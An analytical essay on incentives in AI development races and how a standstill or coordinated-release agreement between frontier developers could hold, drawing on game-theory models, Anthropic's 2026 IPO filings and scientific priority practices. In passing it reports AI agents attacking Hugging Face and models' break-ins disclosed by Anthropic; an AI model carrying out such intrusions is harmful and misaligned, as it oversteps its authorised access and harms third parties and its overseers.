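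Askell and colleagues argue that trust between companies tends to reinforce itself. When a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has more reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Two close frontrunners have a harder time trusting each other than a leader and a distant second do, because either frontrunner could overtake the other with a small breach. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation Askell and colleagues find is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

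They also admit that cooperation in practice is a matter of degree. A company might underinvest in safety without meaning to, or follow its own reading of a vague promise, and its rivals would have no clear rule to enforce. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. That may be false, since latecomers can often copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. If it is false, a developer would gain less by defecting than the tables suggest.

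### How long a company could hide a breach

Frontier developers would repeatedly have to choose whether to keep or break the agreement. This repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can lose the agreement's future benefits.

Suppose each company that complies with the agreement earns p a month, and a company that defects earns d a month until the others find out. The agreement then collapses, and every company, including the defector, earns r a month after that. We assume that d is greater than p, because an undetected defector earns more than it would by complying, and that p is greater than r, because companies earn more under the agreement than after it collapses. The detection lag, L, is the number of months between the breach and its discovery. The monthly discount factor, k, measures how patient a company is. A company with k = 0.95 values a dollar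 due next month at 95 cents today.

A company that complies for ever gets p + pk + pk² + …, which adds up to p/(1 − k). A defector gets d for L months and r afterwards, which adds up to [d(1 − k^L) + rk^L]/(1 − k). Multiplying both by 1 − k shows that complying pays if

p ≥ d(1 − k^L) + rk^L,

which rearranges to

k^L ≥ (d − p)/(d − r).

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains each month before discovery. The bottom is how far its monthly income falls afterwards.

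With illustrative payoffs of p = 10, d = 16 and r = 6, the bound is 6/10, or 0.6. At k = 0.95, complying is the better choice as long as the others would discover a breach within about 10 months. At k = 0.80, they would have to discover it within about 2.3 months. In the next table, p stays at 10 and one other payoff changes at a time.

| Case | Bound on k^L | Longest tolerable lag at k = 0.95 | At k = 0.80 |
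|---|---|---|---|
| d = 16, r = 6 | 0.60 | 10 months | 2.3 months |
| Smaller gain from cheating: d = 12 | 0.33 | 21 months | 4.9 months |
| Larger gain from cheating: d = 26 | 0.80 | 4.4 months | 1 month |
| Milder collapse: r = 9 | 0.86 | 3 months | 0.7 months |

A monthly discount factor of 0.80 values a dollar due in a year at about 7 cents, which looks absurdly low by ordinary business standards. But k also falls if a company doubts the agreement will matter for long. Managers who saw a one-in-five chance each month that somebody would win the race outright, or that a government would take over, would have a k of about 0.80 even if they were otherwise patient.

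The formula assumes an open-ended agreement. If a standstill had a fixed end date, a company that cheated in the last L months would not be caught until the agreement was over. Its rivals would expect this and might cheat a little earlier themselves. The problem is smaller because developers would still deal with one another afterwards.

Ending the agreement after a single breach is also a drastic punishment. It deters cheating best, but it would end the agreement even if inspectors had only mistaken permitted research for a forbidden training run. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from setting off a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also gives a second chance to a developer that cheated.

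The derivation fails if a defector gains a lasting lead. Suppose that after discovery it earns w each month instead of r. Complying is then at least as good as defecting only if p ≥ d(1 − k^L) + wk^L. The right-hand side is a weighted average of d and w, so if both are above p, no amount of patience satisfies the condition. With d = 16 and w = 11, for instance, defecting is worth more than 11 a month, against 10 for complying, however long the breach stays hidden.

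A company caught on its first day would have no lead to keep, so w depends on how long a breach goes undetected. The other parties need to discover the breach before the lead becomes permanent, and they need a way to respond. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, and the prospect of future rounds would then do little to keep them honest.

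### Why close rivals take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known mathematical model of a race to build AI, helps explain why companies cut corners when a rival is near. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

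Each team chooses its safety level as the best response to the others, and that level depends on what the teams know. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.2 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell when a rival is that close, so it chooses a middling level.

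The table applies the model's formulas to teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) and with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but it is sometimes safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

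In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now have leads of a few months and see one another's products and test scores every few weeks, which puts them much nearer to the model's public case. The result makes inspection awkward, since inspectors checking that a rival has stopped could also learn how close it is. But the model describes teams that have no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of a dangerous race, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

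The model leaves out a lot, as its authors acknowledge. In the model, all teams feel the same enmity, and they choose only once, so they never respond to a rival's actions. Only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no company had won the race, so a trailing company's carelessness matters more than it does in the model.

Later researchers changed several of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds. Teams that take precautions pay for them, while teams that skip them move faster but risk a setback, which becomes more likely the more often they skip them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about an unsafe team and refuse its product, whereas nobody can punish unsafe teams in Armstrong's model. Rivals share each round's benefit in proportion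 to their speed, so an unsafe team that is twice as fast as a safe one takes two-thirds. Ignoring the cost of precautions, the unsafe team would gain more by playing safe and taking half if it expected to be exposed in more than a quarter of the rounds.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the single choice but adds a promise by the companies to share extremely large profits. This would probably work like lower enmity in the original model, since a company that would get a share even if it lost has less reason to take risks. These changes affect what teams gain from unsafe play, and none of them overturns the finding about information. That finding still comes from one very simple model, so an agreement's designers should treat it as a warning about what inspectors disclose.

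*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. Company directors may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but the result suggests a weakness in any agreement to halt. A halt keeps the companies in their current order, so those behind have the most to gain by breaking the agreement.

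### Paying for idle machines

Nobody has measured d or k for a real developer, but Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), at least shows something that affects them. By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months. Management says that revenue must grow rapidly to cover its commitments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

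Much of this money is due even if the machines go unused. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* relays Wall Street Journal figures of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". An earlier draft of the prospectus put planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80% of that either could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use, according to Reuters reporting in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The two totals rest on different definitions, so the 80% may not hold for the larger one.

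A company with such bills may still be able to stop. If it must pay a bill whether it complies or defects, the bill lowers p, d and r by the same amount and cancels out of (d − p)/(d − r). But the commitments can make defecting more attractive. If the company has already paid for machines that now sit idle, cheating costs it little extra, which raises d. If it might run out of money, it has little reason to value the agreement's later benefits, which lowers k. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic tells investors that customers pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default.

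Anthropic does not look close to default. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, The Tech Portal reports, almost twice its commitments due in the following year, before counting any sales. If training halted, Anthropic could still use its machines to serve existing customers or for safety research, which received 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

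Some commitments may also be easier to leave than they look. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either side could end SpaceX's May 2026 computing deal with Anthropic, then worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. If the notice clause survived, Anthropic could end one of its largest expenses during a long halt. Its competitor SpaceXAI would then lose that income, and might prefer that Anthropic kept training.

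A freeze on releases would hurt developers that depend on new models for revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic's draft prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive, The Indian Express reports. If every company held back for six months, customers would have no newer model to switch to. But if one company released a new model, it could quickly take many of them, because large customers can change their spending from one period to the next. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

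A developer cannot launch a product in secret, however. Rivals would learn of the breach the same day and could respond by releasing models they had already finished. A developer that secretly trained a model, or used a forbidden one in its own research, could go undetected for much longer. On this reasoning, a release agreement is easier to sustain than a halt, provided the first company to launch cannot keep the customers it wins.

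### What investors expect

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion in the largest flotation on record. They closed the first day just above $97, up 17% (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and restricted shares, which was more than forty times its revenue over the previous twelve months. Buyers at that price are counting on growth. When quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, the valuation investors expected fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie.

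Public shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's management because the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance profit against a wider purpose. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth. But the fourth needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test would come when public benefit became costly.

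Investors therefore have to put pressure on the company in other ways. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and leaves staff poorer. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and founders and other large holders must wait up to a year, so many of them have a personal interest in the share price around May and November 2027. A standstill that began shortly before either date would test their willingness to support it.

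On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi reads the prospectus as a weaker commitment, because it keeps Anthropic's earlier condition that its rivals must slow down too. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, the same disadvantage a company faces when it waits and its rival does not.

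The sale gives some reason for optimism, because investors knew about the delayed training run and still paid more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. The delay was short, though. Altman said OpenAI chose to stay private because of its safety work, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a more commercial reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

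Companies with other businesses can probably wait longer. Google and Meta have advertising revenue, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. In a long halt, Anthropic might lose patience before Google did, even though its managers talk more about the danger.

### When AI speeds up the research

Developers have even more reason to break an agreement if AI can help build better AI. A company that secretly trained a stronger model could use it to develop the next one, so its lead might grow every month, even after others discovered the breach. thezvi describes using AI to build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. A company that believes this will value a lasting lead very highly.

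With the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers guessed at in March, a defector could do about nine months of unaided work in the 2.3 months that the earlier example allows at k = 0.80. Nine months is more than the usual gap between the leading American developers. It is also an upper limit, because Anthropic thought the guess was too high and because faster coding does not remove the need for large experiments. But even a twofold gain would make a lag of several months dangerous.

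Anthropic also tells investors that AI-assisted research might move too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. For a company that takes this seriously, faster research raises both the prize and the chance of disaster, so it could push the company towards either of the two games, depending on which of these the company thinks is rising faster.

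### What holds a developer back

Liability lowers the value of cheating. If each month of secret training carried a one-in-ten chance of an accident that cost the defector 30 in damages, d would fall from 16 to 13, and the tolerable lag at k = 0.95 would rise from 10 months to more than 16. A signed agreement calling the work dangerous would also give plaintiffs useful evidence against the developer. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic concedes that its insurance may not be adequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

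The threat of liability is weakest for the worst accidents, because no court can collect more than a company owns. Askell and colleagues add that the law may not keep up with rapid progress. Within what a company can pay, liability would matter most for accidents large enough to hurt the company but small enough that somebody could still sue.

Reputation seems to matter less to customers than one might hope. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the quarter when it disclosed its models' break-ins. Growth had been much faster in the previous quarter, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of some new models, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps the season. Customers may forgive an accident more readily than a broken promise, and other developers would probably remember a breach for longer than customers would.

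Staff can make defection difficult. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that technology workers already cared a great deal about the social effects of their work, and more than a thousand have since asked for the means to slow AI down. A large training run involves many workers, so managers would have to hide its purpose or persuade everyone to keep quiet. If one engineer talked, the other developers would learn of the breach. But the same workers own shares. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and must wait to sell the rest, so a whistleblower might be reporting a breach that had made colleagues richer.

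Rivals can also own stakes in one another. The Tech Portal reports that Google's holding in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic wins customers from Gemini, Google gets part of the money back through its stake. In Armstrong's model this counts as lower enmity, which gives Google somewhat less reason to cut corners to stay ahead of Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce the enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI.

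Fear of an accident may be the strongest restraint, because it applies even to a company that cares only about its own survival. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" against the whole industry. Managers who believe this should see a race as worse for everyone, and should worry that if they break an agreement, their own company could cause the accident. The fear is a weaker restraint on a company that expects its rival to cheat, because it would suffer from the rival's accident whether or not it waited, and waiting would also leave it behind.

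## How science shares credit and times announcements

Scientists have long raced one another, usually for credit rather than money. By convention, whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the recognition, and a team that loses the race has been "scooped". Journals and governments have found a few ways to make these races less damaging. Under scoop protection, a journal promises not to reject a study because a rival published the same finding shortly before. In paired publication, an editor prints rivals' papers together, and in a joint announcement, rivals declare their results on the same day. Unlike a scientific moratorium, these practices let research continue. They reduce what a team gains by finishing first, which a coordinated release of AI models would also have to do.

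### What a team gains by rushing

Suppose two teams are working on the same problem. The first to publish gets a reward F, and the other gets S. A team with probability p of being first can expect pF + (1 − p)S, which equals S + p(F − S). If rushing raises p by Δp, the team gains

Δp × (F − S).

Suppose two teams split 100 units of reward, and rushing adds 0.2 to a team's chance of being first. On average, rushing gains that team 2 units (0.2 × 10) if the winner gets 55 and the loser 45, but 16 units (0.2 × 80) if the winner gets 90 and the loser 10.

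Rushing also has drawbacks, such as more mistakes. If these reduce a team's expected reward by 5 units, the team should rush under the 90–10 split but not under the 55–45 split. When both teams rush under the 90–10 split, their chances are even again, and each expects 45 units instead of the 50 it would get if neither rushed. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and dividing the reward more equally removes it.

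### What second place costs a scientist

The best evidence on how science divides credit in practice comes from Hill and Stein (2025), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive keeps the deposit secret until publication, or for a year if no paper appears. This let Hill and Stein identify races, in which two teams worked out the structure of the same or a very similar protein and the second team made its deposit before the first team's structure became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

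In one race to determine the structure of an enzyme complex, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited its structure on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited nearly the same structure a week later, although it had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team. Irvine's structure became public in June and its paper appeared in *Science*. Leiden's became public in August, with a paper in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

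That result was close to the average. Winning teams published 88% of their projects, and losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish theirs. Losing projects received 21% fewer citations over five years, so the winner got about 56% of the pair's citations. Winners came somewhat more often from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for this and other differences hardly changed the results.

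The study covers teams that had already finished when a rival beat them, so they had little left to lose. Teams that gave up before depositing anything are not in the data. Those that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own received 28% fewer citations than the winners. Losing also reduced citations to scientists' later work by 20% over the following years, and by 34% for people early in their careers. Winning brought more citations to well-known laboratories, which got 65% of the pair's citations when they beat an obscure one. Obscure laboratories that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

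The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected much worse. They put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the archive's records suggest 3%, and they expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations. Only about 9% of the people invited replied, so the most worried may be over-represented. The table shows how much each division of credit would reward a team for rushing, again assuming that rushing adds 0.2 to its chance of being first.

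| Division of 100 units | Where it comes from | Gain from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | Illustration | 2 |
| 56–44 | Citations in Hill and Stein's races | 2.4 |
| 71–29 | What the surveyed scientists expected | 8.4 |
| 90–10 | Hypothetical | 16 |

So the 55–45 split is realistic for this field, and the 90–10 split is a hypothetical extreme. Scientists who act on their fear of being scooped see three and a half times as much reason to rush as the citations justify, and some do seem to rush. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that teams working on the most competitive proteins deposited their findings two months faster than others. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein concluded that this haste lowers the quality of the work. AI developers may also misjudge the value of coming second, but they have no equivalent archive to check their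 beliefs against.

### Protecting the runner-up

In January 2018, the journal *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal scoop policy, described in its editorial *The importance of being second* (2018). After a rival publishes the same finding or posts it as a preprint, a team has six months to submit its own study. The journal may consider later submissions case by case, and every study must still meet its usual standards. The editors argued that a result is more believable when two groups reach it independently, and that this is even better than a later replication.

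PLOS reported in *Making strides in research reporting* (2021) that it had extended the policy to all its journals in 2020. The policy also protects a team if a rival publishes after the team has submitted its study, according to PLOS's *Complementary Research*. The journals *eLife* and *The EMBO Journal* have similar protections for manuscripts under review. A team with these protections can spend another month checking its results without worrying that the journal will then reject them as no longer new.

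Six months suits structural biology because getting from raw data to a deposit usually takes one to two years, so a team that is nearly done can finish in time but one that hasn't started probably can't. In AI, the same window would usually cover the whole gap between the leading American developers, and it might protect distilled copies as well as independent work.

Scoop protection removes the journal's penalty for coming second, though readers may still prefer the first paper. Hill and Stein roughly separate the two effects. When both papers in a race reached a ranked journal, the second received 16% fewer citations. The gap fell to 4% after they accounted for the journal, so most of the loss came from publishing in a worse one. If every journal protected second papers and readers behaved as before, the split might narrow to about 51–49, and rushing would gain only 0.4 units. This estimate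 is probably optimistic, because a paper can end up in a worse journal for reasons other than timing.

Leading journals have been slower to accept the idea. Scooped papers sometimes appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of them were already under review when the rival paper came out. One publisher would share its records with Hill and Stein only anonymously, because it did not want people to know that it printed scooped papers. Journals compete to publish new findings, so a journal that protects runners-up may fear losing prestige to one that doesn't.

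Paired publication goes further by having both parties publish together, so that neither is first. In the most famous example, Charles Darwin learned in 1858 that Alfred Russel Wallace had independently arrived at the theory of natural selection. Darwin's friends had writings by both men read at the same meeting in London, and the Linnean Society then published them together. Today an editor who receives two similar manuscripts may briefly hold one back to print both in the same issue.

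Hill and Stein left such pairs out of their study, along with papers released less than two weeks apart, because neither team had clearly won. But when the losing team's structure came out within about a month of the winner's, they found no difference in citations. When it came out eight months later, it received about half as many. Weaker teams may also be slower, so the delay itself may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the pattern suggests that readers give both teams about equal credit when they finish close together.

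But the team in front has to accept a smaller reward. If it would get 56 units for being first and 50 for a tie, it gives up 6 by waiting. If the split were 90–10 instead, it would give up 40 and probably refuse to wait. An editor can make the smaller loss easier to accept because both teams already trust the journal with their unpublished work. Frontier developers have no editor who sees all their unreleased models.

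### The human genome truce

The two sides racing to read the human genome negotiated a tie. The Human Genome Project, an international public consortium, began in 1990 and later agreed to add new data to public databases every 24 hours. In 1998, the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera Genomics, which sold genetic data to drug companies and universities. He promised to finish in three years for $200 million, according to TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000), while government scientists had originally expected to need 15 years and $3 billion.

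By March 2000, talks between the two sides had collapsed amid insults. President Bill Clinton sent his science adviser a note saying "Fix it…make these guys work together". Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's share of the public project, then invited Venter and Francis Collins, the project's unofficial head, to his house on 7 May for pizza and beer. They met at least twice more and reached an understanding. *Nature*'s editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020) credits the deal mainly to Patrinos and to Eric Lander, whose institute hosted one of the public sequencing centres.

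Collins and Venter both had reasons to settle. Collins was under pressure from colleagues and President Clinton. Shares in Venter's company, Celera, had dropped from $189 to about $149 after Clinton and British prime minister Tony Blair declared in March that genomic information should be free. On 26 June, Collins and Venter stood beside Clinton at the White House, with Blair joining by satellite, as their teams jointly announced a first survey of the genome. Clinton also voiced support for biotechnology companies and for patents on genetic discoveries, which the editorial describes as repaying Celera's promise to publish.

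Neither team had finished sequencing the human genome. The public project had read about 97% of the letters but knew the order of only 53%, and TIME judged Celera to be well ahead. The public project's scientists disagreed, partly because Celera had used their data. A joint announcement spared both teams from settling who had won. Both kept sequencing throughout the negotiations, so coordinating the announcement didn't slow their work.

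The two sides also agreed to try to publish their papers at the same time but separately, and to avoid criticising each other in public. They did not settle who could use Celera's data. Journals normally required authors to deposit genetic sequences in GenBank, a free public database, but Celera wanted to keep its data on its own website so that competitors could not resell them. *Science* accepted this in December 2000. Smaglik (2000) reported in *Nature* that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million letters of sequence without signing a contract, while privately funded users had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data.

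*Science*'s editor, Donald Kennedy, said it would be better to have all the data in one place, but that the terms at least made public what Celera might otherwise have shown only to subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal on Publishing Genome Paper Criticized* (2000). Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health who had advised *Science* on the terms, worried that other scientists would start withholding data too. The Cambridge biologist Michael Ashburner complained that Celera wanted both commercial advantage and academic glory. The public team moved its paper from *Science* to *Nature* in protest, according to an account quoted on the blog Sandwalk (2021). The Scientist's *Negotiating the Human Genome* reports that Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who advised Celera, joked that Israeli–Palestinian peace talks were nothing compared with these negotiations.

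The two papers appeared in February 2001, within a day of each other. Reporters had promised not to describe them until Monday 12 February, but some published over the weekend, and the embargo had collapsed by Sunday afternoon. *The genome has landed* (Moore, 2001) recounts that the promise to avoid public criticism was also broken. Venter accused the consortium of wasting public money, and John Sulston, who had led the main British sequencing centre, replied that Celera's method had failed without public data.

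Russo reports in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that Kennedy later called the special terms "an aberration" but would not rule out allowing similar terms again. Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that by the time Celera stopped selling subscriptions and put its sequences in GenBank, it had made hundreds of millions of dollars from them. The company was able to share the credit within weeks of the first meeting at Patrinos's house, but it kept control of its data until it no longer wanted to sell them.

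### Why customers are harder to share

Frontier developers are in Celera's position because they sell the thing they would have to share or hold back. Credit is easier to share because outsiders award it and can do so late. Readers can cite two papers as easily as one, and an editor can restore much of the credit a team lost by waiting if the editor prints its paper next to its rival's.

Nobody can restore lost sales in the same way. Suppose a new model earns its developer 10 a month while it is the best available, and 5 a month once a rival has an equally good one. If the developer finishes two months ahead and waits for the rival, it gives up 20. A citation or a prize may record that the developer was first, but it won't replace that income. The rival could pay compensation, if antitrust law allowed it, but the two companies would have to agree on how much the head start was worth. A research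 lead is even harder to give back, because the company may already have used the better model to build the next one.

Credit matters to many people who build AI. Researchers who came from universities often want to publish, earn other scientists' respect, and have their names on important results. Companies also care about recognition, because a reputation for being first helps them hire researchers and raise money. A rule that protected credit would give these people one less reason to hurry, but it would do little for an employee whose savings are in company shares, a manager who fears that a more careless rival will take the lead, or someone who simply wants to see what the next model can do. Hill and Stein's figures come mostly from academic laboratories, where commercial pressures are weaker.

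### GPT-2 and its copies

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model it wasn't trying to sell. In February, it published a research paper on the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually coherent text. But it released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and used the intervals to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the risks.

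OpenAI lost little by waiting. It already had the scientific credit from the February paper and had no paying customers to lose. But other groups could build similar models. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made his own 1.5-billion-parameter version and would publish it on 1 July. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. In an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he wanted to help establish a norm that researchers could take time over safety without someone else undercutting them. His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original, so withholding it did more to support that norm than to protect the public.

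On 20 August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their full-size replication. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. They had promised OpenAI nothing, so they broke no agreement, but their release removed much of the reason to wait, whatever Leahy and the other groups had decided.

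OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, so the early copy did no obvious harm. If the model had been more dangerous, more people might have held back, or a copy might have been more valuable to anyone who didn't. The computing for the Brown copy was worth about $50,000. A 2026 frontier model costs far more to train, so fewer outsiders could now make a copy before the developer releases its model, but most of those who could are large companies with customers of their own.

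### A common release window

To adapt paired publication to AI, developers could agree to release new frontier models only at fixed times, such as the first week of each quarter. A company that finished a model in mid-January would then have no head start over a rival that finished two weeks later, because neither could launch until April.

A fixed calendar with quarterly release windows would remove the race during most of the quarter but intensify it just before each window closes. Suppose a developer expects to finish its safety tests one week after a window closes. Without a calendar, skipping a week of tests would let it start selling one week earlier. With quarterly windows, it would start selling twelve weeks earlier, because it could launch just as one window closed instead of waiting for the next to open.

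A window that opens when the first model is ready would avoid this. The first developer to pass agreed tests would notify a neutral body and wait, say, 60 days. Any rival that passed by then could launch on the same day, and the others could launch when they were ready. Like the six months that PLOS allows, the wait would give a team that was nearly finished time to check its work. A team that missed the date by a week would launch only a week later. The neutral body would not need to tell rivals that the wait had begun, just as a journal editor can hold two manuscripts without telling either team about the other. Secrecy about who is ahead may also make the race safer, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests.

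The first developer would still give up 60 days of selling the best model. That is a large part of a lead of only a few months, and Anthropic in particular earns most of its revenue from recent models. A developer that leads now might be behind next time and benefit from the rule, so developers that expect to take turns leading have more reason to accept it than one that expects to stay ahead. The rule would also need a provision for launches by developers outside it. Once a few newspapers broke the genome embargo, the others had no reason to keep it, and developers would probably react the same way.

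Like any agreement that covers only releases, a window would not restrict internal deployment, so the leader could spend the 60 days using its unreleased model to get further ahead in its research.

### Sealed results and early access for defenders

Developers could also separate the date they reach a capability from the date they announce it. Scientists have done this for centuries. In 1676, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which established that he had the idea but didn't reveal what it was. He gave the solution two years later. Similarly, the Protein Data Bank can record the date of a deposit while keeping its contents secret.

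An AI developer could have an outside evaluator test a new model, seal the results and record the date. Or it could publish a cryptographic hash of the results, which is a short string of characters calculated from them. Nobody can work out the results from the hash, but once the developer releases them, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they have not changed. The developer could then wait six months to launch and still prove that it had reached the capability first.

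A hash proves only that a document existed, so the evaluator would still have to make sure the results were true. It would also have to choose the tests in advance and eventually open every sealed result. Otherwise a company could seal twenty claims and reveal only the one that made it look best.

A sealed date removes a reason to release early, but it leaves the harder problem that a company still benefits from training a capable model first. Developers could weaken that incentive by agreeing to treat any results within six months of each other as a tie, much as a journal with scoop protection treats a late paper as new. This would help with researchers who want recognition, but it wouldn't reduce the revenue or research lead a company gains by being first.

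Giving defenders early access is a more practical reason to delay, and the practice is well established in software security. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, privately tells a company about a flaw in its software and gives it 90 days to fix it. If the company meets the deadline, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Otherwise, it usually publishes when the deadline passes. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Project Zero reported that by early 2020, companies were fixing about 98% of the flaws before their deadlines.

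Project Zero loses little by waiting because it still gets credit when the details come out and isn't trying to sell the flaw. The software's maker has a reason to hurry because it knows the date attackers will learn about the problem. An early-access period for a new AI model could put the same pressure on software companies. For 90 days, only they and other defenders could use the model to find flaws, and they would know that everyone else was about to get it.

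Here, though, the developer would lose sales during the delay. It could recover some of that revenue by charging defenders for access, but those customers would then get a better model than their competitors, and the developer might be tempted to choose customers for commercial reasons. The delay would also have to end early if a rival released an equally capable model, as Project Zero shortens its deadline when attackers already know about a flaw.

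A fixed deadline works better for a single software flaw than for an AI model. A browser company might repair thousands of flaws in 90 days and send the repairs to its users automatically, but a hospital might take years to replace the software in its machines. Software patches also wouldn't stop someone from using the model for persuasion or to design a biological weapon. A 90-day delay therefore makes most sense for models whose main new danger is hacking, and only if the defenders who most need the time can use it.

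## What a standstill agreement must specify

A standstill is harder to specify than a 90-day delay for a finished model. The delay has an end date, and anyone can see whether the developer kept to it. For a standstill, the parties must agree in advance which work stops, what starts the halt, who decides, how long it lasts, what ends it, and what happens to a company that cheats.

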